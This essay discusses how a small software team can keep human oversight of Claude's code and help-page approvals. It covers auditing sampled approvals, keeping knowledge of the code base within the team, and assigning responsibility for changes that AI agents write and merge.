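Rules and samples are a reasonable way to oversee how Claude performs on a class of changes. People can use them to see whether Claude's approvals of help pages are good enough, and stop those approvals if not. But they don't provide oversight of any particular change, so a team that has told customers that a person checks every change can't keep that promise by sampling. Anthropic's course on AI review has people consider whether a change does what the plan intended and whether its risk is acceptable. Somebody has to look at each change to answer those questions, even if they don't read every line.

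A manager can find out whether the auditing works by asking when someone last changed a rule because of what they found in a sample of Claude's approvals. If no rule has changed for that reason in a year, either Claude's approvals are remarkably good or nobody is reading the samples carefully.

### What the team stops learning

Even if AI approvals were perfect, a team would know less about its own software. Osmani (2026) says in *Agentic Code Review* that reviews used to spread this knowledge as a side effect. A senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it, so people kept up with each other's changes and learned how the system fitted together. Agents now write code much faster than anyone can read it.

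The Claude Code team seems fairly relaxed about this. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete picture of the code base. That is true of most large programs and was true before AI. But the blogger claudenews points out in *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head* (2026) that getting by without a complete picture doesn't mean nobody needs one. If Claude both writes the code and explains it on request, a team needs a way to notice when the explanation is wrong.

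At least one person at a small company needs to understand each part of the code, though no one needs to understand all of it. When customers start seeing double charges on a Saturday night, Tom can ask Claude how refunds work, but he has to judge whether the answer is right while money is leaving the account. The audit depends on the same knowledge, because someone who hasn't read the shop's code for a year will be worse at spotting a bad approval and at writing the rules.

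The re-reading can help with this if the team assigns it with learning in mind. Maya could re-read changes to the part of the shop that Tom usually handles, and Tom could re-read changes to hers. Once a month, a developer could use the code to explain to the others how one important calculation works, without asking Claude. If nobody can explain how the shop calculates a refund, the team should go back to reading changes to that code before merging them, even if Claude's approvals have been faultless.

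### Who answers for a fault

The Claude Code team's rule is "You land it, you own it", where landing a change means merging it. GitHub similarly advises Copilot users that anyone who commits code is responsible for it, including code that an AI wrote, and should understand what it does.

The rule is harder to apply when an agent merges a change than when Maya writes and merges it herself. Wu told Willison in July that Claude Tag, the Claude agent that works in a team's chat channels, was landing 65% of the product engineering team's pull requests. An agent can't lose a bonus, apologize to a customer or get up at 3 a.m. to repair the checkout, so a person has to own those changes too. The obvious choice is whoever asked for the change. If an agent started the work by itself, the owner should be the person who set it up to do so.

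It is unfair to hold people responsible for a change unless they have some control over it. If GitHub lists Maya as the author of 15 pull requests a day that Claude wrote, repaired and approved, she can't have understood them all, and blaming her for a fault in one of them won't make the next one safer. A manager who wants authors to answer for their changes has to give them time to read the final version, and has to accept that they will sometimes delay a merge.

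The author shares responsibility for a mistake with the people whose decisions let it through. Suppose Claude approves a help page with a wrong refund deadline, and nobody notices for three weeks. Maya is responsible for the page, whoever wrote the rule that let Claude approve it is responsible for the rule, and the manager who cut the time for re-reading is responsible for the delay in catching the error. The shop can make this clear by naming an owner in each rule's `purpose` line and recording every approval Claude gives, along with the version of the policy that allowed it.

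A customer who relied on the wrong deadline will still go to the shop for a refund, and the shop can't refer them to Claude.
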